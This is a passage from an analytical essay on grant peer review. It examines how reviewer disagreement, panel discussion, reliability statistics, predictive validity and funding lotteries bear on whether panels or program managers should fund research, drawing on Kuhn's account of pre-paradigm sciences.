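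The contested proposal in the example above has a variance of about 14.7, which by this rule would be worth almost 1.5 points, more than the 0.25 by which it lost. This extrapolates the estimate, since Carson and colleagues' own examples already treat a variance of 9.5 as high. The effect on more ordinary scores is modest. When they applied the scientists' preferences to four sets of review scores, about 5% of funding decisions changed.

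Scientists whose research was close to a project gave more weight to disagreement among reviewers, and applying their preferences raised the share of decisions that changed to about 10%. Scientists far from the project gave disagreement almost no weight. So although experts scored nearby work most harshly in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, they seem more willing than outsiders to overlook someone else's harsh score.

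Carson and colleagues asked another 250 scientists to choose four of ten projects, then told them the budget had shrunk to three projects. The scientists tended to drop a project that had divided its reviewers more than the ones they kept. When the budget grew to five projects, they did not favor contested projects for the extra place. A manager with a small budget might therefore be as cautious as a panel.

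The choices were hypothetical, and only about 9% of the scientists contacted completed the survey. The main limitation is that the study measured scientists' preferences and doesn't show whether contested projects turn out better.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 rejected papers from a major machine-learning conference that publishes the scores of its rejections. Wang compared several ways of choosing a small number of them to rescue each year and checked how often other researchers later cited the chosen papers. Papers with the best average scores were cited more than papers drawn at random. Papers that divided reviewers most were cited roughly as often as random ones. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer were also cited about as often as random ones, so a lone high score appears to have been mostly noise.

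These were finished papers, so Wang's results may not carry over to research plans. Citations are also a poor measure of novel work, which tends to collect them slowly, and Wang could verify them for only about 70% of the rejected papers. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the reviewer who gave the 10 was the one who understood the proposal.

Novel proposals may not be the ones reviewers disagree about most. At the medical school, scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others, and according to Wang, the study of 49 journals also found similar disagreement over novel and conventional manuscripts. Gallo and Schmaling did find that risk makes reviewers' scores vary more. Averaging scores may therefore hurt risky proposals, but there is little evidence that it hurts novel ones.

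Panels do more than average scores, however, because their members hear one another's opinions and may change their own scores. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested the effect of seeing other reviewers' scores in two real grant competitions at an American medical school, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. Evaluators scored a proposal alone, then saw a range of scores that the researchers had made up but presented as other reviewers', and could revise their own score.

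Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points, on scales of 8 or 9 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. After evaluators saw lower scores, 85% of their comments dealt with the proposal's merits, usually its weaknesses. One evaluator went from 5 to 3, citing a factor the applicants had failed to control for. After evaluators saw higher scores, 74% of comments dealt with the proposal's merits, and more evaluators just wrote that they trusted their own judgment.

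In the four-reviewer example, changes of this size would lower the two enthusiasts' scores by 0.76 each and raise the two skeptics' scores by 0.45 each. The contested proposal's average would fall from 5.75 to about 5.6, while the proposal with four 6s would stay at 6. Discussion would widen the gap from 0.25 to about 0.4 points, a modest change but enough to matter near a funding line.

Even this may overstate the effect. Evaluators who had already given a very high score could only see lower ones, and those who had given a very low score could only see higher ones. Among evaluators with middling scores, who could see either, the changes were closer in size, at 0.63 down and 0.56 up (0.66 and 0.50 after adjusting for the original score).

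Lane and colleagues also estimated that the revisions would have displaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other. They used only cases where the invented scores happened to match what other reviewers really thought, which left 160 scores for 72 proposals, or about two each. Rankings based on so few scores change easily.

The study's title also goes further than its data, because Lane and colleagues did not measure how novel or risky the proposals were. Their argument, a plausible inference, is that discussion favors proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses, and that bold proposals tend to have more weaknesses.

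A manager who reads outside reviews before deciding is in a similar position to Lane and colleagues' evaluators, and might start looking for faults after reading one harsh review. But the scientists in Carson and colleagues' survey gave high and low scores about equal weight. They had not scored the projects themselves, so they had no earlier opinion to defend and no reason to feel careless for missing a flaw. A manager may do best to read the reviews before committing to a score.

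### What applicants dare to propose

Scientists can see all this coming and choose their projects accordingly. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, a statistician and a biologist, built a mathematical model of that choice. They assume that scientists value an experiment for changing beliefs, so that its expected value is:

value = sum over all possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × how much that outcome would change beliefs)

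People with different beliefs assign different probabilities to the same outcome. When scientists choose a project with publication in mind, they use their own probabilities, because the result will be known by the time referees read the paper. When they apply for a grant, the reviewers' probabilities count, because the result is not yet known.

Suppose the lab is 90% sure that its nerve implant will work, and everyone else puts the chance at 10%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that one experiment would settle the matter. In their numerical example, Gross and Bergstrom use the Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting, to value a change in belief as the square of the change in probability. If the implant works, other scientists move from 0.1 to 1, a change worth 0.9² = 0.81. If it fails, they move from 0.1 to 0, a change worth 0.01. The table compares this project with a question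 on which everyone, including the lab, thinks both answers are equally likely.

| Who estimates the value | Implant | 50:50 question |
|---|---|---|
| Grant reviewers, before the work | 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.25 |
| The lab, expecting to publish | 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73 | 0.25 |

A lab that only had to publish would choose the implant, but one that needs a grant would do better to propose the 50:50 question, even though it expects the answer to change other scientists' beliefs much less. Real experiments are less conclusive, and Gross and Bergstrom find that this limits the appeal of long shots even for publication, because scientists who are almost certain that a claim is false will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke.

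The reviewers in this model mark the implant down because they sincerely expect it to fail, not because they are biased or careless, and they might be right. The lab's 0.73 rests on its own confidence, and inventors are often too confident. So the model explains why proposals are more cautious than published papers, but a funder can't conclude from it that the caution is excessive.

Gross and Bergstrom give another example of why the instructions to reviewers matter. Suppose 70% of scientists are convinced that there is no life on Mars, the other 30% are equally convinced that there is, and someone proposes an experiment that would settle the question. Reviewers who are asked how much they would learn themselves would say nothing, because both camps expect the experiment to confirm what they already believe.

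A reviewer who asks "what would the field learn?" gives a different answer. Those who doubt there is life expect the 30% who believe in it to change their minds, and those who believe in it expect the 70% who doubt it to change theirs. The average value is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. To answer this question, a reviewer has to know how opinion in the field divides, and Gross and Bergstrom suggest that panel discussion helps reviewers find this out. A manager working alone would have to learn it in some other way.

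The model also assumes that scientists agree on how to interpret a result, even when they disagree about what it will be. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that one might call this agreement the paradigm. If alignment researchers lack it, as premise 3 claims, a finished experiment may not change their minds, and reviewing work after it is done loses some of its advantage.

The evidence that applicants behave this way is less developed than the theory. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of scientists who had received rapid grants for Covid-19 research. Asked what they would do with steady, unrestricted funding at their current level, 78% said they would change their research direction "a lot", and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely. The question was hypothetical, but the shares are large.

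*The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* used interviews to compare five large project grants with three prizes. The grant proposals contained risky elements, but applicants had kept them out of the core so that they could fail without endangering the project. Scientists interviewed for *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)* had heard of applicants who won grants for work they had already done and spent the money on more innovative research. These accounts are second-hand, and nobody knows how common the practice is, but we would expect it from the model, because an applicant who already has the result no longer depends on the reviewers' guess about it.

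In a later paper, *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) give another reason for scientists' caution, unrelated to grant review. The scientific community can see a researcher's results but not how hard the researcher worked or how risky the project was. When a project produces nothing, the community can't tell whether the researcher was unlucky with a bold idea or lazy. To encourage hard work, it therefore has to reward results, so scientists choose safe projects that will show they have been working.

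A program manager who visits the lab and follows its milestones can often tell bad luck from laziness, and can fund the team again after an honest failure. But the team's members also need jobs and promotions, which depend on what the rest of the field sees. A young researcher might therefore reasonably turn down a sympathetic manager's funding for a project with a 5% chance of success.

### What a single decision-maker would remove

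When a manager decides alone, nobody averages the scores and an enthusiast doesn't have to face a room of skeptics. Pooling reviewers' judgments is probably the smallest of the three sources of the penalty. On the available evidence, averaging and discussion shift scores by tenths of a point and change perhaps one funding decision in 10 or 20, and they affect contested proposals more clearly than novel ones. By contrast, the adjusted penalty in the medical school's individual scores was 2.67 points, though that estimate is shaky.

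Having a manager decide instead of a panel does not remove the reviewer's misjudgment. Talking with applicants may reduce it, and managing a portfolio may reduce the fear of failure, but a manager who shares the field's assumptions will probably misread the same proposals.

Applicants also still have reason to be cautious, because a manager decides before the work is done, but they now have to convince one manager instead of a panel. Suppose one expert in ten believes in wireless nerve implants. A panel's average will reflect the nine who don't, and a single manager has a 90% chance of being one of them. With ten managers who think independently and hold their own budgets, the chance that at least one is a believer rises to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Most of the gain therefore comes from having several managers who disagree. In a small field where one funder provides much of the money and its staff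 move in the same circles, ten managers may give an applicant little better odds than one.

Managers can also avoid part of the problem by paying for a cheap first experiment and deciding whether to fund the rest when the result is in. Review panels can do this too, and NIH's do something similar when they renew grants, though it may not be enough. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novel projects were more likely than others to be renewed, but that risky ones, including those that changed direction, were less likely.

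## How far reviewers agree, and what their scores predict

Premise 2 of the case for program managers is that reviewers agree poorly with one another. Most studies of single reviewers support this. But funders rarely rely on a single reviewer, and how poor the agreement looks depends on how many scores they average and which proposals are compared. Poor agreement is a reason to distrust panels only if it makes their scores worse at identifying good research, and showing that requires separate evidence.

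### Agreement and prediction are different things

Reviewers' scores can match one another or predict how the research turns out (predictive validity) without doing both.

Suppose three reviewers of the wireless nerve implant all score it by the number of papers the applicants have published. They will agree almost perfectly, but their scores may not help a funder predict whether the implant will work. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, suspect that something like this happens at NIH. Of the criteria they score, NIH reviewers came closest to agreeing on the quality of the investigator, perhaps because papers and past grants are easy to count.

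For the opposite case, suppose a project's results depend equally on whether its method is sound and whether its question is important. One reviewer judges only the method, and the other only the question.

| Proposal | Score for the method | Score for the question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first reviewer's score for a proposal doesn't help predict the second's, so the correlation between their scores is zero. Yet the average of the two scores ranks the four proposals correctly, which neither reviewer could do alone.

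Disagreement between reviewers does harm when it comes from error, as when one reviewer misreads the plan, but it can help when it is informative. The standard statistics don't distinguish between the two.

### Putting a number on agreement

The most common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. The rest comes from reviewers scoring the same proposal differently. Suppose proposals differ in quality by a standard deviation of 1 point and reviewers make errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Squaring these gives variances of 1 and 4, so the intraclass correlation is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. This number, also called the reliability of a single reviewer, is the correlation one would expect between two reviewers' scores of the same proposals.

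Krippendorff's alpha compares the average squared gap between two scores for the same proposal with the average squared gap between any two scores in the whole set. In the example these are 8 and 10, so alpha is 1 − 8/10, which is again 0.2. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means that the scores match no better than chance, and a negative value means that they match worse than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, treats values above 0.8 as reliable and values from 0.67 to 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions. Researchers often call an intraclass correlation of 0.75 "good".

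Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out. With three reviewers the error variance in the example falls from 4 to 4/3, so the reliability of the average is 1 / (1 + 4/3) = 0.43. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer for any number of reviewers k, starting from the reliability r of one reviewer:

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, the average of six reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.6, and it takes 16 reviewers to reach 0.8. Each added reviewer raises reliability by less than the one before. These figures come from the Spearman-Brown formula, which assumes that reviewers err independently. That is doubtful once they have talked to one another.

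The largest set of real scores comes from Norway. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four funders, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders. They averaged about 3.5 to 4.7 reviews per application, which raised the reliability of the average score to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, they would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Earlier estimates for one reviewer are similar, at 0.17 to 0.37 for the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund.

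Reliability can be low even when reviewers give an application similar scores. At the Foundation Dam, one of the four Norwegian funders, a typical score was only 0.54 points from the average for its application, the smallest gap of the four. At the Kavli Trust, another of the four, the gap was a full point. Yet reliability was lowest at Dam (0.18) and higher at Kavli (0.26), because the scores of Dam's applications differed much less from one application to another.

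This also explains part of an apparent exception. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, found very high agreement among the experts, usually three per application, who assess applications for these European fellowships and training grants. But they measured agreement by how many points apart the scores were, and they suggest the scores may have been close partly because the applications were strong. Dam's reviewers would also appear to agree closely by this measure.

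### A reliability of zero

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 scientists review 25 real NIH applications using the agency's procedure. The scientists did not agree in their scores or their written critiques. The estimated reliability of the scores was zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching only 0.14. Pier and her co-authors concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research, and critics have cited their result as proof that peer review is arbitrary.

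However, NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers saw few of the weak ones that a real panel has to deal with. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of proposal quality was 1 point. If removing the weaker proposals cuts that to 0.3 points, the reliability of one reviewer drops from 0.2 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 4), or about 0.02, even though the reviewers are exactly as good as before.

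Real scores show the same effect. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications from 2014 to 2016, good and bad alike, the reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three. Dropping the worst-scoring applications lowers the figure, which reaches zero when only about the top 70% remain. The same thing happens with 72 applications to a much smaller biomedical program. When the best-scoring applications are dropped instead, the estimate reaches zero only when fewer than about 45% remain, so reviewers seem better at telling bad proposals from very bad ones than good from very good. Zeros are also more common because, with only two or three scores per application, the usual estimation method can return exactly zero when the true value is somewhat higher.

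So the experiment does not show that reviewers choose at random among everything NIH receives. But the reply may overstate how much selecting the better applications lowers agreement, because it selects them by the same scores that it then tests for agreement. Keeping the top 70% by average score removes much of the difference between the averages, including differences due to chance, and leaves the spread around each average as it was. In the experiment, by contrast, separate NIH panels had chosen the applications beforehand.

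A rough calculation shows how much a narrow range of applications can lower reliability. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve, that one reviewer's reliability is 0.34 across all applications, and that a separate group of three reviewers picks the top 18%, about the share that NIH was funding. The variance in quality among the chosen applications is then about half that among all applications, and one reviewer's reliability falls to roughly 0.21. That is well below 0.34 but above 0.14, the upper end of the experiment's interval, so the narrow range probably accounts for much of the experiment's result but may not account for all of it.

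Forscher and colleagues found something similar when they had 412 scientists each review three of 48 NIH proposals. NIH had funded half of these at the first attempt (average score 1.9 on its 9-point scale) and had rejected the other half in the version used here (average score 3.9). This is a wider range, and each proposal had 21 to 30 reviewers, so the estimates are steadier. Even so, the reliability for overall impact was only 0.2 with three reviewers, and reaching 0.5 would take 12. For significance, it would take 17 to 21. Forscher and colleagues also report that reviewers were particularly unreliable on innovation, NIH's closest equivalent to a novelty score.

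The table applies the Spearman-Brown formula to each of these estimates.

| Applications | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues: 25 at NIH, all eventually funded | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| Forscher and colleagues: 48 at NIH, all eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.20 | About 36 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues: four Norwegian funders | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 14 to 8 |
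| Random sample of 2,076 at NIH | 0.34 | 0.61 | 6 |

The two lowest rows differ from the top two in whether reviewers knew who was applying, as well as in the range of quality. In both experiments the researchers replaced the applicants' names with invented ones, while real reviewers know who is applying. Reviewers who share an opinion of a famous lab will agree more, which could make real panels more reliable without making them better at judging plans.

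Reviewers agree more often about weak applications than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), two reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. A panel's judgments are therefore much more reliable when it has to weed out bad proposals than when it has to choose the best tenth.

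### What discussion does to agreement

If discussion brings a panel's members closer to a common view of a proposal's merits, two panels that discuss the same proposal should also end up closer to each other. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, tested this by having four mock panels review the same pool of 25 cancer applications. The panels had 8 to 12 members each, 42 in total, and a retired NIH official helped make them realistic. Three members of a panel read each application in advance, and the panel discussed only the better-scoring half, as NIH panels do.

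Discussion increased agreement within panels. The three assigned reviewers typically started about 2 points apart on the 9-point scale and finished about 1 point apart. Average alpha within a panel was 0.09 before discussion and 0.67 for the final scores of all members.

Agreement between panels fell, however. Alpha for the panels' average scores dropped from 0.23 before discussion to −0.05 afterwards. Three panels gave one application, which the researchers called "Abel", scores of 20, 29 and 50 on NIH's final scale of 10 (best) to 90, and the fourth panel never discussed it. Carnes and Pier's slides for NIH, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), report that the more a panel's members converged on an application, the further their panel's score tended to be from the other panels' scores (a correlation of −0.61).

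The recordings show how this can happen. All three reviewers assigned to an application called "Molloy" gave it a final score of 4. The chair remarked that the panel had raised some serious concerns for a score as high as 4. One reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two followed, though nothing new had come up about the research. Another panel gave the same application a 3. Each panel seems to have worked out its own idea of what a 4 meant.

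The evidence on differences between panels is thin, since only 12 applications were discussed by two or more panels. For those 12, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel rose from 0.7 to 1.3 points, a borderline significant change (p = 0.051). Final scores also exist only for applications that a panel thought worth discussing, so the fall in alpha may partly be another effect of a narrow range. A Finnish study that Pier, Raclaw and colleagues cite gives some support. It randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that scored the same 65 applications, and discussion did not make the scores more reliable.

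A panel's unanimity is weak evidence that it is right. The Spearman-Brown formula also applies less well to panels, because twelve reviewers who persuaded each other to give a 5 provide much less information than twelve who scored independently.

### How often the draw of reviewers decides

A program may have low reliability and still make mostly the same decisions with different reviewers, because many proposals are far from the funding line. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) worked out how many decisions could have changed with different reviewers in the 2009 competition run by the National Health and Medical Research Council, Australia's main funder of medical research. The council received 2,705 proposals. According to LabOnline's *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance*, 45 panels of 7 to 13 members scored them,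 and each proposal's score was the members' average.

Graves and colleagues used the differences between members' scores to estimate which results might have changed by chance. They sorted the proposals into three groups:

- 255 (9%) would always have won funding.
- 1,662 (61%) would never have won funding.
- 788 (29%) would have won on some occasions and lost on others.

The council funded 620 proposals, so 365 of the winners (59%) came from the third group and could have lost. Likewise, 423 of the rejected proposals could have won.

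Critics of panels can correctly cite the 59%, and defenders can correctly reply that the choice of reviewers made no difference for seven in ten proposals. An applicant near the funding line has good reason to care more about the 59%.

These figures are estimates from one set of scores, because no second panel scored the proposals. If the members influenced each other before scoring, their scores would be closer together than those of independent reviewers, and the method would understate how much a different panel might have changed the results. The mock NIH panels suggest this effect could be large.

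### Whether scores predict results

Li and Agha (2015) ran the largest test of whether review scores predict what a grant produces. Like Azoulay and Greenblatt's study of renewals, it used NIH R01 grants. They linked 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 to the resulting publications, citations and patents, and compared these with each grant's percentile score, where 0 is the best. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, from Science in the Classroom, reprints the paper with explanatory notes.

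Li and Agha found that a percentile worse by one standard deviation, about 10 points, was associated with 19% fewer citations for the grant. They then compared only grants that the same study section had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, citations, grants, career stage and institution. The same difference in percentile was still associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. So the scores contain information that a funder could not have learned from the applicant's CV.

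The gap was larger for exceptional papers. Grants scored one standard deviation worse produced 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations, and the link was strongest among the best-scored grants. This counts against the view that reviewers cannot tell good work from great work. But scores did not help to avoid work that hardly anyone cited.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argued that older grants with poor percentiles were irrelevant because NIH now seldom funds anything beyond the 20th percentile, so they kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better. Within this group, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given a more productive grant and a less productive one picked at random, the more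 productive one has the better percentile only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants in the top two percentiles got more citations than the rest, but 17% of those with a perfect percentile of 0 had no citations.

The two sets of numbers are consistent. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Nineteen percent of 291 is about 55 citations, or less than a tenth of that standard deviation. Squaring the ratio (0.096) gives just under 1% of the variance. The scores therefore predict citations, but luck and other factors the scores don't capture matter far more for any particular grant.

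An applicant at the 12th percentile who loses to one at the 9th has good reason to think the decision was arbitrary, but an average gain of 15% is still useful to NIH because it chooses thousands of grants.

Smaller studies disagree with one another. Fang and colleagues mention two that found no correlation between percentiles and productivity, one of over 400 renewals at one NIH institute and the other of 1,492 grants at another. With 400 grants a correlation of 0.1 would be easy to miss, but with 1,492 it should usually show up. But Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, found that, among 227 biomedical grants, those with the best average scores got about twice the usual number of citations for their field. A review of this research by Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, quoted in *Individual versus general structured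 feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (2021), concludes that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

Citations also come from the same community as the reviewers. If a field has a blind spot, its members will give a low score to a proposal that falls in it and then fail to cite the resulting papers, so the score will look accurate. Patents are a partial check, because private firms hold most of the patents that draw on NIH research. Li and Agha found a similar gap in patents, of about 14%.

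### The proposals nobody funded

All the studies above look only at funded research. Li and Agha did this deliberately. A grant pays for staff and equipment, so if funded applicants publish more than rejected ones, the reason may be the money rather than the reviewers' foresight.

Leaving out the rejected proposals narrows the range of scores, which weakens any correlation with results, just as it lowers measured agreement among reviewers. If NIH funded a random sample of everything it received, scores would probably predict results better than they do among the proposals it funds now. This is one reason not to judge the whole system by Fang and colleagues' 1%.

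The second limitation favors the critics, because a study of funded grants cannot show which good proposals a panel rejected. If a poor score kept a lab from building the wireless nerve implant, there would be no papers to count. Li and Agha think it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects high-potential applications, because better scores generally went with better results among the grants it did fund. That is a reasonable guess for ordinary proposals but a weaker one for very novel proposals, which might be rare exceptions to the trend and whose low scores are what is in dispute.

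Li and Agha's data include a little evidence about applications that would normally be rejected. About 1% of the grants had percentiles worse than 50, and NIH staff must have chosen them in spite of their scores. These grants got more citations than the trend predicted, and among them a worse score went with more citations. Li and Agha infer that when program officers make a rare exception, they tend to find applications that are better than their scores suggest. The group is small, and officers who made many more exceptions might choose less well.

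### Drawing lots

A partial lottery is a natural response if reviewers can recognize weak proposals but not rank strong ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers could identify the best 20% of applications and that NIH could then choose among these at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already begun choosing projects for its Explorer Grants by lottery. In *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, Pier and her co-authors also recommend removing the weaker proposals and drawing lots among the rest. Forscher and colleagues call a lottery "intriguing".

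In the Australian competition, the council might have funded the 255 proposals that would always have won, rejected the 1,662 that never would have, and drawn 365 winners by lottery from the remaining 788, giving each of those a 46% chance. Chance was already deciding many of these cases, and a lottery would make that explicit.

Supporters make several arguments for this:

- It saves work. Reviewers no longer have to separate the 9th percentile from the 12th, a distinction their scores barely support.
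- Nobody can mark a proposal down for being unusual once it is in the draw. Forscher and colleagues cite simulations in which random funding sped up discovery by reaching projects that reviewers had overlooked.
- It would teach the funder something. Because the draw is random, winners and losers are alike on average, so the funder could measure what its money achieves. It would also see how projects turn out that it would otherwise have rejected.

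The strongest argument against a lottery is that it discards the little that scores predict. Suppose NIH can fund half of the applications in the top 20%. The winners' average percentile is about 5 if it funds by score and about 10 if it draws lots. By Li and Agha's adjusted estimate, that difference of 5 percentile points corresponds to about 8% of citations. The real loss might be larger, since scores predicted best at the very top. Wang also found that picking rejected machine-learning papers by average score beat picking them at random. Whether a cheaper and less cautious process would justify an 8% loss depends on how much reviewing the lottery saves, and reviewers would still have to read every proposal to decide which ones enter the draw.

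A lottery also helps novel work less than it may seem to, because the proposals that reviewers mark down most heavily may never reach the draw. In the Australian example, a very novel proposal among the 1,662 would still have no chance. To help it, the council would have to lower the bar for entry, which would also mean funding more bad projects.

Some critics will also object that a draw gives rejected applicants no reasons and leaves no one responsible for the choice. Supporters can answer that reasons are of little use if another panel would have given the opposite ones. Another remedy is to keep ranking applications but use more reviewers. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.34, going from three reviewers to six raises the reliability of their average score from 0.61 to 0.76. This doubles the reviewing workload and does not correct a penalty that all the reviewers share.

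A lottery is only one way to use reviewers who can do no more than sort proposals roughly. Fang and colleagues say that NIH could choose within the top 20% at random "or according to programmatic priorities", meaning by its staff's judgment. Poor agreement among reviewers doesn't favor a lottery over program managers, or the reverse. A manager would have to choose better than a random draw among proposals that experts found hard to rank, but nobody can be sure that one would.

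### Disagreement as error and as information

The discussion so far has treated disagreement mostly as error, and some of it certainly is. Hesselberg and colleagues borrow a classification from *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Some reviewers are stricter than others overall, and some are stricter on particular kinds of proposal. The same reviewer may also score the same proposal differently on another day, which can only be error.

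In Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, one of the researchers behind the 25-application experiment explains that individual reviewers were consistent but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. A funder could easily correct for this by comparing each score with the reviewer's usual one. But in Norway, removing every reviewer's overall strictness or leniency would have cut disagreement by only about 1.5%, because most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications.

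If useful disagreement exists, one would expect to find it there. A reviewer who has built implants may see a flaw that the others can't. A second result fits this idea. Hesselberg and colleagues found that outside experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average. They had expected the experts to agree more. The experts may have known enough to see real grounds for dispute, or they may simply have received the most difficult applications. The data don't show which, although the next section's comparison of disciplines is relevant.

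Barnett and colleagues tested whether proposals that divide reviewers might be riskier, with more failures and more big successes. Among the 227 grants they studied, greater disagreement between reviewers did not predict more citations, and citations did not vary more among the contested grants. Disagreement about a proposal's goals might still be more informative than disagreement about its methods, but they had only total scores, so they could not test this.

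Their sample also had few, if any, of the most interesting cases, which are proposals that one reviewer loved and the others disliked. The funder supported only 11% of its applicants and ranked them by average score, so such proposals would have had little chance of funding. The contested grants in the sample were therefore mostly ones that one reviewer disliked and the others liked. The result is evidence that a lone objector can be ignored without much loss, but we can learn little from it about a lone supporter, a case covered in "What changes when one person decides".

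To settle the question, a funder would have to support a random selection of the proposals that divided its reviewers, then see whether the enthusiasts or the skeptics were right more often. Barnett and colleagues mention such a lottery as one way of funding contested proposals. The evidence would take some years to collect, and the funder would need to keep every reviewer's score, not just the average.

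## Does peer review need shared standards?

Premise 4 of the case for program managers is that peer review needs shared standards. If this is true, and alignment research has no such standards, then panels are a worse choice for alignment than for cancer research. The premise rests on Thomas Kuhn's account of how young sciences differ from mature ones, but one of the best objections to it also comes from Kuhn's work.

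### Kuhn on fields without a paradigm

In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn's first example is the study of light. Before Newton, no theory of light had won general acceptance. One school took light to be particles that objects give off. Another thought it was a change in whatever lies between the object and the eye, and a third thought that something coming out of the eye was also involved. Each school emphasized the effects its own theory explained best, and either patched the theory to cover other effects or left them for later.

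Each writer on optics therefore had to build the subject up from its foundations, with no standard methods and no standard list of effects to explain. They often wrote as much to answer other schools as to describe nature. Newton drew on their work, and Kuhn counts them as scientists, but he thinks what they produced together was something less than a science.

Research on electricity went through a similar stage in the early eighteenth century. Most of the leading experimenters read one another's work, yet there were almost as many theories as experimenters. Kuhn sorts the theories into three groups. Some electricians thought the basic phenomena were attraction and the charge produced by rubbing. They treated repulsion as a sort of mechanical bounce and put off studying conduction. Others considered repulsion as basic as attraction. A third group thought electricity was a fluid that runs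 through conductors, and had trouble explaining many attractions and repulsions.

The fluid theory gave several of its supporters the idea of bottling the fluid, which led in the early 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the most effective argument for his theory, which became the field's paradigm even though it could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. By about 1780 electrical researchers no longer had to argue about foundations, because they had learned from the same model solutions which problems were worth tackling and what counted as solving one.

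In *The Resolution of Revolutions*, a later chapter of the same book, Kuhn argues that the first supporters of a new approach have to back it for its promise, because the older approach has usually solved more problems by then. Grant reviewers are in much the same position. In the last chapter, Kuhn adds that before a field has its first paradigm, evidence of progress is very hard to find except within schools. Each school can see its own advances, but its rivals dispute the assumptions behind them.

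### How a divided panel might choose

Suppose a funder in 1740 had asked one electrician from each group to score four proposals from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). Three were bold, each from a different group, and the fourth was a catalogue of the materials that attract chaff when rubbed.

| Proposal | Attraction theorist | Repulsion theorist | Fluid theorist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate stronger charges by rubbing | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
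| Measure repulsion between charged bodies | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Bottle the electric fluid | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Catalogue the materials | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The panel chooses the catalogue because nobody objects to it. Kuhn thinks this sort of work is typical of a field without a paradigm, where people collect whatever facts are at hand because they cannot tell which ones matter. If the funder can afford two projects, the panel has no basis for choosing the second.

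This is the best case for premise 4. The premise can allow reviewers to measure different things. In the earlier example, one reviewer judged a proposal's method and another judged its question, and the average of their scores was useful because a good result needs both. The electricians' scores don't combine this way. When the attraction theorist gives the bottle a 3, he means the project rests on a mistake about what electricity is, and the average of his 3 and the fluid theorist's 9 doesn't measure anything in particular.

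The funder could avoid this by choosing all its reviewers from one school, but it would have no neutral way to decide which school. In a postscript written in 1969, Kuhn accepts that the members of each school share a paradigm of a sort, so a field without a common paradigm has several sets of standards. Fluid theorists would probably have funded the bottle, while attraction theorists would probably have funded more work on rubbing.

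### Low agreement in fields with a paradigm

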